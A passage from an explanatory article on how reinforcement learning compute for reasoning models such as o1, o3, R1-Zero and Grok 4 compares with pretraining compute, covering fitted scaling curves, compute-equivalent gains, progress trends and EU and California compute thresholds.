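Ord finds the same exchange rate in OpenAI's charts of score against cost, where o3 matches o1 at about a third of the cost. He also sees a threefold gap in tokens between o3 and GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which would fit the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute. But Ord inferred the tenfold figure from the pattern, so it is not further evidence for the pattern.

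### What changed between o1 and o3

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, four months before releasing it. The programmer Simon Willison, taking live notes, recorded AIME 2024 scores of 56.7% for o1-preview, 83.3% for o1 and 96.7% for o3. The first two scores match the majority-vote scores in OpenAI's September appendix, so the o3 score is probably a majority-vote score too. If so, o3 answered 29 of the 30 questions correctly and o1 answered 25.

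That gain of four questions reflects longer reasoning at inference as well as extra training. In *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by an order of magnitude. It also reported that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and latency, so longer reasoning does not explain the whole improvement.

OpenAI also used reinforcement learning to teach o3 to use tools. Given a Python interpreter and one attempt per question, o3 scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 and the smaller o4-mini scored 99.5%. OpenAI warned against comparing these results with scores without tools, since a program can solve some AIME questions by trying every possibility.

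The combined chart supports Ord's calculation only if its axis measures RL compute alone. The presenters did not explain the axis, but Epoch AI gave two reasons for reading it that way in May 2025, as part of a forecast. First, the earliest o1 point has 10,000 times less compute than the final o3 and still scores about 25%. A model with so little total compute, pretraining included, would probably be hopeless at the AIME. Second, if the axis included pretraining, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining, which makes little sense.

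It is not publicly settled whether o3 has the same base model as o1. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI's Nat McAleese described o3 as "powered by further scaling up reinforcement learning beyond o1". His description gives the main source of the improvement but doesn't rule out a new base model, and OpenAI's launch post doesn't name one. A better base model could have raised o3's part of the combined chart, but it would not affect o1's three orders of magnitude.

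### The price of another tenfold increase

Ord works out what each step costs by counting pretraining as 1 and assuming that o1's reinforcement learning added 1% to it. The table continues his calculation:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Growth in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
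| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

On these assumptions, the step from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by 9%. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have required about three times as many tokens per question. For a company with many users, those extra tokens would have taken more compute than the extra training did.

Once a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies its total training budget by 5.5, and it can expect about the same 16-point gain. After that, each further tenfold increase raises the total budget almost tenfold.

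### Grok 4

xAI's launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart of pretraining and RL compute for each generation of the model. Ord reads it as showing that the two were about equal for Grok 4. xAI said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3, according to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, an article for The Information.

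Other statements from the launch do not exactly match this. R&D World quotes Elon Musk as saying that xAI increased training tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again for Grok 4. It also reports co-founder Jimmy Ba's claim that Grok 4 had ten times more RL compute than any rival. If pretraining compute stayed the same while RL compute grew from a tenth of that amount to an equal amount, total training compute grew only 1.8 times. In that case, Musk's second tenfold increase can refer only to reinforcement learning.

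Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, that half was about 1,200 times R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours. The estimate is based partly on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up from Grok 3, so it is not an independent check on the chart.

Parity could also mean different things depending on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Relative to pretraining, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning was roughly ten times larger in GPU-hours than in FLOP. If xAI's chart shows chip time, Grok 4's reinforcement learning may still have used far fewer FLOP than its pretraining.

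The effect of the extra compute is hard to isolate. R&D World reports that Grok 4 Heavy solved more than half of the text questions on a very difficult general exam, while earlier models scored in the single digits. But Grok 4 Heavy also had tools and several agents working together, and separating their contribution from that of reinforcement learning would require a score for the same system with less training.

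### Other disclosed ratios

Few developers publish enough to calculate a ratio. Epoch AI worked out the figures for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, from Nvidia, and Phi-4-reasoning, from Microsoft:

| Model | Reinforcement learning | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| R1-Zero | about 10²² FLOP | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
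| Olmo 3 (32 billion weights), last 1,550 steps | 113,000 GPU-hours | 11% of GPU-hours |
| Grok 4 | not disclosed | about 100%, by Ord's reading |

The Llama-Nemotron figure is based on 140,000 H100-hours at an assumed 30% of the chips' peak speed, which Epoch AI flags as uncertain for reinforcement learning. At the speed of R1-Zero's chips, the same hours would give only 1 to 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 0.03% to 0.05% of pretraining compute.

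Epoch AI estimated that Phi-4-reasoning generated about 460 million tokens during reinforcement learning (90 steps × 64 problems × 8 answers per problem × about 10,000 tokens per answer). R1-Zero generated at least 50 times as many. Even so, Phi-4-reasoning and Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored well on benchmarks, and Llama-Nemotron was comparable to R1 and o1.

The Nvidia and Microsoft models needed so little reinforcement learning because they had already learned from other reasoning models. Nvidia first fine-tuned its model on reasoning written by R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from o3-mini. R1 and o3-mini had found those solutions through their own reinforcement learning, which is not included in the ratios for the Nvidia and Microsoft models. Counting only the last round of R1's own training understates the contribution of reinforcement learning in the same way.

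The size of the distortion depends on the teacher. By Epoch AI's FLOP estimate, adding all of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning to Llama-Nemotron's total would increase it by at most about a sixth. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute o3-mini, Phi-4-reasoning's teacher, took. If it took as much as R1-Zero, the teacher's share was 200 to 400 times larger than Phi-4-reasoning's own. A low ratio for such a model reflects the compute needed to copy a method of reasoning that another developer had already used compute to discover.

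In June 2025, Patel and AJ wrote that most labs still spent little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. They saw the supply of suitable problems as one of the main obstacles. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 problems in one stage of training for Qwen3, but each had to be new to the model and as hard as possible while still within its ability. Finding such problems takes a lot of filtering and many trial answers.

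### A curve with a ceiling

OpenAI's charts show a straight line over the range they cover, but accuracy cannot pass 100%. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the share of correct answers after an amount C of RL compute, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

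They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 answers to each. These are the fitted values for four of the runs, with Cₘ in GPU-hours:

| Run | Cₘ | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% |
| The same model with longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% |
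| The same model with larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% |

The run with larger batches used 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For Scout, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted performance up to 45,000.

This test was easier than it sounds. Based on the values in the table, the 8-billion-weight model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. Even if the model had started from zero, the second half of the run could have added only about 3 points. Khatri and colleagues used three repeated runs at a smaller scale to estimate an error margin of 2 points on the ceiling.

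Predicting that the curve would flatten was still an achievement. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to almost the same data, and 74% when fitted with more of the early training left out. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times.

Some changes of method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. Because of rounding, the software that writes answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which disturbs the update. Using more precise numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early version of the method from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers also raised the ceiling, but the model needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. Scout, a larger model, overtook the smaller model's final performance with a sixth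 of the RL compute the smaller model had used.

These curves rise much faster than OpenAI's. With B at 1.70, a model goes from 10% to 90% of its possible gain as compute grows about 13-fold, whereas OpenAI's combined chart is still rising after a 10,000-fold increase. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because Khatri and colleagues had first fine-tuned their model on reasoning examples. They also trained repeatedly on one fixed set of problems. OpenAI may have kept its curve rising by adding new problems and improving its methods, in which case the slope of its chart doesn't measure the effect of compute alone.

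AIME 2024 scores also rose with compute in these runs, but Khatri and colleagues did not fit the curve to those scores. They prefer held-out problems of the same kind as the training set, because scores on an outside exam may not follow compute as predictably. Small-batch runs, for example, stopped improving on outside exams while still improving on the held-out problems.

### Straight lines and S-curves in 2026

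*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a straight line or an S-curve better predicts scores later in training. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base for 200 steps, fitted both to its scores on outside exams, and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Within the first 200 steps, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable.

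The straight line and the S-curve diverged afterwards, and which one predicted better depended on the training data. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. When the training set also included 5,000 programming problems, progress slowed and the S-curve was more accurate on several tests, including the AIME. Predictions were generally fairly reliable for mathematics but often wrong for programming and planning.

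Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically, in a simplified model of training, that both curves closely approximate progress over a limited range. A good straight-line fit, including in OpenAI's charts, is therefore weak evidence that a ceiling is far away.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a similar trend, with pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Accuracy on unseen tasks also improved smoothly. Steps are an imperfect measure of compute because each step uses more of it when answers are longer.

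Meta also penalised Muse Spark for long thinking. On the AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. Later its answers grew longer again and it improved further. RL can therefore make reasoning more efficient, at least for part of a run.

### How to divide compute between the two stages

Khatri and colleagues kept the base model fixed within each run, so their curves cannot show whether a developer should use additional compute for pretraining or reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied that choice with chess, where models small enough to train many times from start to finish can still play reasonably well.

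They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games. They then fine-tuned models on examples that explore possible continuations before choosing a move, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. For four model sizes, they started reinforcement learning from many different points in pretraining. The results fit this formula:

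score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

L is the model's error in predicting moves at the end of pretraining, C is its RL compute, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f gives the expected score at C₀, and the slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Better pretraining raised both, since f is higher when L is lower and g was larger for models pretrained on more data.

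Shen and colleagues used this formula to estimate how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with total compute, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million. These shares apply to single attempts, and for pass@16, extra pretraining was often the better use of compute.

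R1-Zero's share was far below 20%, and parity would be 50%. If the chess result applied to large language models, it would suggest that DeepSeek had stopped early and that xAI had gone past the best share. But the largest budget in the estimate was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/3,300 of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3-Base, and the best share was still rising at that budget.

The evidence from language models is more limited. Shen and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text and ran reinforcement learning from 14 checkpoints. Later checkpoints again scored higher and improved faster. Shen and colleagues did not work out how best to divide compute for mathematics.

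### Ord's case that cheap scaling is ending

In November 2025, Ord concluded that reinforcement learning might bring another jump or two beyond GPT-5, after which further increases would be too expensive. Most later progress would have to come from longer answers.

Ord compares reinforcement learning with the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier estimates, one from board games, suggest that matching such a step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, or about 1,000,000 times more compute. By Ord's estimate, developers had already increased RL compute by about that factor while at most doubling their total training costs. Another such increase would multiply the total cost by a million. At Epoch AI's cost figure for training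 Grok 4, that would come to $490 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

The final estimate is uncertain because the errors in each step of the calculation multiply. If 100 times more inference compute were enough to match a GPT step, the answer would fall from 1,000,000 to 10,000. The exchange rate between reinforcement learning and inference also comes mainly from one company's results on one exam. The slope can be calculated without the missing numbers on the axes because it requires only relative compute, but outsiders still do not know how OpenAI counted that compute.

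The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also by Ord, suggests a cause. Late in pretraining, each token gives the model about 3 bits of new information. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail reward gives at most 1 bit for a whole answer. For a 10,000-token answer, that is 30,000 times less information per token. Ord cautions that these are upper limits, and that one bit about success on a task may be more valuable than many bits about the wording of a web page.

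A constant disadvantage of this kind would mean reinforcement learning needs more compute from the start, but would not by itself flatten its slope on a logarithmic chart. Answers that get longer during training could flatten it. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. A developer that keeps answers short, as Meta tried to do, could avoid some of this extra compute.

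The most serious objection to Ord's forecast is that methods and data can improve. Ord extrapolates from OpenAI's practice up to early 2025, but Khatri and colleagues raised a ceiling by nine points when they changed numerical precision. Developers also had little reason to economise while RL compute was cheap. Once it takes up half the budget, spending more on finding good problems makes sense. Shen and colleagues also found that better pretraining can steepen the RL slope, so the two kinds of training should not be extrapolated separately. Pretraining was still improving too, as Meta reported matching the abilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

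Ord also expects reinforcement learning to improve the skills it targets more than a model's general ability. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that training on the same mathematics problems raised mathematics scores for both Qwen and Gemma, Google's open-weight model, but on many tests in other subjects, one model's score rose while the other's fell.

### The forecast of convergence

In May 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in RL compute would slow. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the compute used in the largest training runs by about 2026. After that, it would grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year.

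The forecast took R1 as one possible starting point and used Epoch AI's early estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which was 40 to 80 times too high. At the predicted pace, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes 7 to 11 months from that estimate and 11 to 20 months from R1-Zero's actual level. The longer range still puts convergence between the end of 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

If Ord reads its chart correctly, xAI had reached parity by July 2025, two months after the forecast. In November, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to parity but had not reached it. Meta's 2026 post gives no ratio for Muse Spark. The prediction about compute therefore looks right for xAI and remains unconfirmed for the others.

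Epoch AI added only that progress in reasoning "may" slow down once RL compute had converged. Models have kept improving at mathematics since then, up to the perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. That does not refute Ord, because he allowed for another jump or two and the developers have not shown how much of the improvement came from RL compute. The AIME cannot settle the question either, because at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, o3's 88% would reach 100% with only six times more.

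## What the jump does to curves of score against training compute

On a chart of AIME scores against training compute, reinforcement learning appears as an almost vertical step. Training R1-Zero from V3-Base raised the score by 62 points but added less than 1% to the training compute. A curve based on pretraining alone would predict a gain of about a tenth of a point from that much extra compute. Forecasters can adjust the curve in several ways, but each adjustment fails for some models. The step also matters for laws that use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight.

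### The logistic curve

The usual S-shaped curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of training compute:

p(C) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₅₀)))

Here p is the expected share of correct answers, C is training compute, C₅₀ is the compute at which a model would solve half the questions, and k is the slope. The formula is easier to use in logits. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% is 0 logits, 9.3% is −2.28 and 74.4% is +1.07. The curve becomes a straight line on this scale, and each tenfold increase in compute adds k logits.

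Suppose the slope is 2 logits per tenfold increase. A model that scores 9.3%, as GPT-4o did on AIME 2024, would then reach 43% with ten times the compute and 85% with 100 times. RL compute moves it much less, because a small percentage of extra compute is a tiny distance on a logarithmic axis:

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Distance moved along the log₁₀ axis | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
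| 0 | 0 | 9.3% |
| 1% | 0.004 | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.02 | 9.7% |
| 20% | 0.08 | 10.7% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 15.8% |
| 1,000% | 1.04 | 45% |

If each tenfold increase in training compute takes up 5 centimetres on a chart, adding 1% more compute moves the model 0.2 millimetres to the right, and adding 5% moves it 1 millimetre. o1's score of 74.4% would appear 65 points above GPT-4o's at almost the same horizontal position.

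A single logistic curve could pass through the points for both GPT-4o and o1 only if it were implausibly steep. Even if o1's reinforcement learning added 5% to training compute, the slope would have to be about 160 logits per tenfold increase in compute. On that curve, GPT-4o with 10% less pretraining compute would have solved fewer than one AIME question in 10,000.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The curve's slope converts a jump in score into a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in pretraining compute that would have had the same effect:

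gain = 10^((logit after − logit before) / k)

From GPT-4o to o1, the AIME score rose by 3.34 logits. The equivalent compute depends on the slope:

| Slope (logits per tenfold increase) | GPT-4o's predicted score with ten times the compute | Compute-equivalent gain of o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 2,200 times |
| 2 | 43% | 47 times |
| 3.34 | 74% | 10 times |

The same two exam scores can therefore imply a gain of 10 or 2,200. The starting score also matters, because small differences in score near zero are large in logits. With a slope of 2, the gain falls from 47 to 34 if we use OpenAI's other figure for GPT-4o, 12%.

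The AIME is a poor exam for estimating the slope because most models before o1 scored close to the bottom of the curve. Suppose one such model solves 1 question out of 30, and another with ten times the compute solves 3. The slope is then 1.17, and the gain for o1 is about 720. The gain would be 170 if the larger model had solved 4 questions, and 39,000 if it had solved 2.

### Epoch AI's estimates

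In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the gain for real models. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT series, found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that compute by GPT-4o's. The gain for o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9 times. Epoch AI also estimated gains for other OpenAI reasoning models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the OTIS Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond and the hardest level of MATH. These ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

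The gain varied between exams, and the order of the exams differed between models. With a limit of 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the mock AIME was four times its gain on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH. Epoch AI estimated a gain of 9 on GPQA Diamond for o1 at its high setting, but it had no mock AIME score at that setting from which to make the same estimate for AIME-style questions.

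The amount of compute a score gain is equivalent to depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that GPQA Diamond scores rise by about 12 points per tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, o1's 26.7-point lead over GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests is equivalent to about 170 times more compute, compared with 9 times on the curve for the GPT series.

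The two trends differ partly because they cover different models. Denain included models from many companies, and some recent models beat older ones that had used the same compute, which can flatten the overall slope. Within the GPT series, newer models had both more compute and better methods. Attributing all their progress to compute makes the curve too steep, so o1's gain looks small. Epoch AI acknowledges that ignoring the better methods could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning.

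It lists several other reasons for caution. It had too few data points to fit good curves for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and it lacked compute estimates for Gemini. Some scores could reflect contamination. The pairs are also uncertain, since o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. V3 and R1 make a poor pair because V3 had learned from an early version of R1, which Epoch AI says was built on the older DeepSeek-V2.5.

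The estimate also depends on answer length, so the same weights have a different compute-equivalent gain at each thinking limit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain tended to rise with the limit.

Large gains may also correspond to pretraining runs that are impossible to carry out. Epoch AI points out that there is not enough pretraining data for a run many orders of magnitude larger than Grok 4's. Synthetic text could make up the shortfall, but it would probably change how scores rise with compute. So a gain of 2,200 is best read as a distance along an extrapolated curve.

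Despite these problems, a central estimate of 10 for less than 20% more compute is strong evidence of a large improvement in method. Epoch AI thinks that, at least on these tests, the improvement may exceed the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models.

### Counting all training compute

The simplest fix is to plot scores against the sum of pretraining and RL compute. This counts the compute correctly, but if reinforcement learning added 1% to pretraining compute, the curve predicts a score of 9.4% for o1, so the jump remains. Total compute can also rank models in the wrong order. On AidanBench, a test of open-ended answers, o1 scored higher than GPT-4.5, a later chat model that Epoch AI thinks probably took more training compute.

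This repair works better as RL compute grows. On Ord's assumptions about cost, and at 15.5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, the slope against total compute falls quickly:

| Rise in RL compute, relative to pretraining | Growth in total compute | Points per tenfold increase in total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09 times | 420 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8 times | 60 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times | 21 |
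| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times | 16 |

The last two slopes resemble the 17 points that Denain found per tenfold increase in pretraining compute on the hardest level of MATH. AIME scores can't rise by four such steps, so the calculation applies to a harder exam with a similar trend. It suggests that the near-vertical step occurred when RL compute was tiny. Once RL dominates the budget, scores rise against total compute at an ordinary rate, although the curve stays above the one for pretraining alone.

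A curve of score against total compute still counts a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same as a FLOP of pretraining, so it would predict the same score for two models with the same total but different shares of reinforcement learning, even if one had none.

### Plotting equivalent compute

A forecaster could instead multiply a reasoning model's compute by its compute-equivalent gain. With a gain of 10, o1 moves one unit to the right on the log axis, back onto the GPT curve. The gain is calculated to produce this fit on one exam, so the fit on that exam is no evidence that the method works. To show that it works, the method would have to predict scores on other exams.

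No single equivalent compute figure for o1 fits every task, because it would predict too much improvement on some and too little on others. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across its collection of benchmarks. Scores were essentially unchanged on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 points on most of the rest. Reasoning models showed little advantage at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, though ten times more pretraining would probably have helped with at least some of these tasks.

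A fixed multiplier also becomes out of date when developers use more RL compute. If a model is pretrained with 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning has the same effect as ten times the pretraining, the saving depends on how much compute the reinforcement learning used. If it used 1 unit, the developer has matched a 10-unit pretraining run with 2 units, a fivefold saving. If it used 10 units, the developer has used 11 in total, and the larger pretraining run would have taken less compute, assuming that enough data existed. The compute-equivalent gain is 10 in both cases because it leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning.

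The conversion becomes unstable again near the top of an exam's score range. With a slope of 2, going from 97% to 99% corresponds to 3.6 times as much compute, but the difference is less than one question on a 30-question exam.

### Adding inference compute as a second axis

Part of the jump comes from longer answers, which a curve indexed only by training compute leaves out. Adding them turns the curve into a surface:

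logit(p) = a + k log₁₀ C + m log₁₀ T

T is the number of tokens the model generates per question, and m is the gain in logits from a tenfold increase in T. The slope of OpenAI's inference chart for o1 corresponds to an m of about 1.4.

Adding answer length as a second axis, which turns the curve into a surface, works for a single trained model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores with thinking on and off can then be plotted at the same training compute but different answer lengths. If the trend continues, the surface can also predict the score at an untested length limit.

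The surface fails if m is the same for every model. With m at 1.4, it predicts that generating 64 answers instead of one would raise GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to about 56%, but a majority vote over 64 answers reached only 13.4%. A better formula would let m depend on how much reinforcement learning the model had received, but fitting it requires results at many levels of both reinforcement learning and inference compute, which outsiders rarely have.

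The surface also doesn't account for the growth of reinforcement learning. When RL compute is comparable to pretraining compute, C combines two kinds of training with different effects, so the formula needs a separate term for each.

### Fitting reasoning models separately

Another option is to draw separate curves for chat models and reasoning models. If the two curves have the same slope, this is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed gain. For example, with a slope of 2 logits per tenfold increase in compute, raising the curve by 3.34 logits is the same as multiplying compute by 47.

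A shared shift can be tested on the other comparisons. Adding o1's 3.34 logits to each starting score on AIME 2024 gives these predictions:

| Models compared | Score before | Predicted after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base and R1-Zero | 15.6 | 84 | 77.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 16.0 | 84 | 61.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral Medium | 26.8 | 91 | 73.6 |
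| V3 and R1 | 39.2 | 95 | 79.8 |

All four predictions are too high, by 6 to 23 points. The starting scores range from 15.6% to 39.2%, but a higher start did not reliably lead to a higher finish, partly because distillation had already raised V3's score. A separate curve for reasoning models, with its own slope, can allow for this because it doesn't need a "before" score.

The weakness of this approach is that it divides models into only two groups. V3 counts as a chat model even though it was trained on reasoning data, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls into either group depending on whether extended thinking is on. Within the reasoning group, RL compute ranges from under 0.01% of pretraining compute to about 100%. If newer models have more of both kinds of training, some of the gains along a curve plotted against pretraining compute will come from reinforcement learning. The curve will then predict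 too high a score for a model whose developer enlarges only the pretraining run.

A separate fit is probably the most useful of the four repairs for forecasting the next reasoning model from similar recent ones. Deciding how to divide a training budget requires pretraining and RL compute as separate inputs, as in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, because total compute is too coarse and a reasoning label provides too little information.

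### Faster progress over time

Separate trends have also done well when plotted against release dates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from April, tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks
- the time horizon calculated by the evaluation group METR, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
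- an index of mathematics tests, including the OTIS Mock AIME
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks

The researchers fitted each curve to early models, checked its predictions for later ones, then added a data point and repeated the test. They focused on predictions up to six months ahead. On the first three measures, a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

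WeirdML V2 scores showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted them best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.

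The result is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that reinforcement learning caused it. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so we cannot separate their effects by date. The three measures on which progress sped up also concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers.

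An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, found that the best score on its index began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024. April was five months before o1-preview, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else contributed. The index still shows a clear jump at o1. It rose by 3 points from the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4o in August 2024, and by another 13 to o1 in December. GPT-5 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 20 points apart on the same index.

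These trends track scores over time, so they don't show how scores depend on compute. Progress can speed up because developers use more compute or because each unit of compute raises scores more. Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that the growth of RL compute on a log scale would slow by a factor of four to seven once it caught up with pretraining compute. The faster trend should weaken at that point if it came from growth in RL compute, but it could continue if it came from better methods.

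The April test cannot show which of these happened later in 2026. The perfect Olympiad scores in July do not show how fast models were improving at mathematics by then, and the AIME is now too easy to measure this. By December, Epoch AI was also calculating separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model can receive an index score only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that domain, so exams it has nearly mastered cannot determine its index score alone.

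### Laws that use compute thresholds

The European Union and California both use training compute to identify the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires developers to publish safety information.

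California and the EU both count compute used for reinforcement learning. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) includes compute for the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The annex on compute in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) requires more interpretation because it does not name reinforcement learning. It includes all compute that directly contributes to updating a model's weights, and compute for generating non-public training data, even samples that the developer discards. Under these rules, the compute used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning and to update the model based on them should count.

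In the EU, developers may leave the training of some related models out of a model's compute count. These include reward models, the second network that PPO uses to predict rewards, and a "parent" model used in distillation. A model trained on a reasoning model's solutions can therefore gain much of its ability while its compute count leaves out the reinforcement learning that produced those solutions.

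The exact rules hardly matter for a run the size of R1-Zero's. V3-Base's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Adding less than 1% leaves it far below both. An extra 1% puts a model over the EU threshold only if its pretraining took more than 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If models were spread evenly, on a log scale, over the tenfold range below a threshold, adding 1% would move about 1 in 230 over it, and adding 5% about 1 in 47. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, much larger than either addition.

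If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, as it may have for Grok 4, total compute would double, and about 30% of the same models would move across the line. How compute is counted would then matter too, since generating the answers takes about a quarter of the compute for basic reinforcement learning.

Developers can also overestimate FLOP if they calculate it from chip time. The EU guidelines allow this method, which multiplies the number of chips, their hours, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The guidelines' worked examples assume a share of 50%, but R1-Zero's chips reached 1% to 2%, so using 50% would overstate its compute by more than 20 times. Even with that overestimate, training V3-Base and R1-Zero would total about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

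The small amount of compute behind the jump matters more for the EU's rule on companies that modify someone else's model. As a rough test, the European Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For V3-Base, a third is 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 70 to 140 times as much as R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used. Another company could therefore have added 62 points to V3-Base's AIME score without coming close to the threshold. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the one-third figure by saying it expects that much compute to change a model significantly, but R1-Zero shows that far less can be enough.

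The EU guidelines also let a provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and submit benchmark forecasts based on scaling analyses as evidence. A forecast from a pretraining curve could badly understate the model's scores after reinforcement learning, so the regulator would need to know which kinds of training the forecast covers.

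Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the 10²⁵ compute threshold, which tens of models were expected to pass within months. The Commission had not committed to an update. The EU amended the AI Act later that year, but the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the main changes, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no changes to the compute thresholds.

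A higher threshold would cover fewer models but would be no more sensitive to reinforcement learning. Under the AI Act, the Commission can address that problem by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no such alternative to its compute test.
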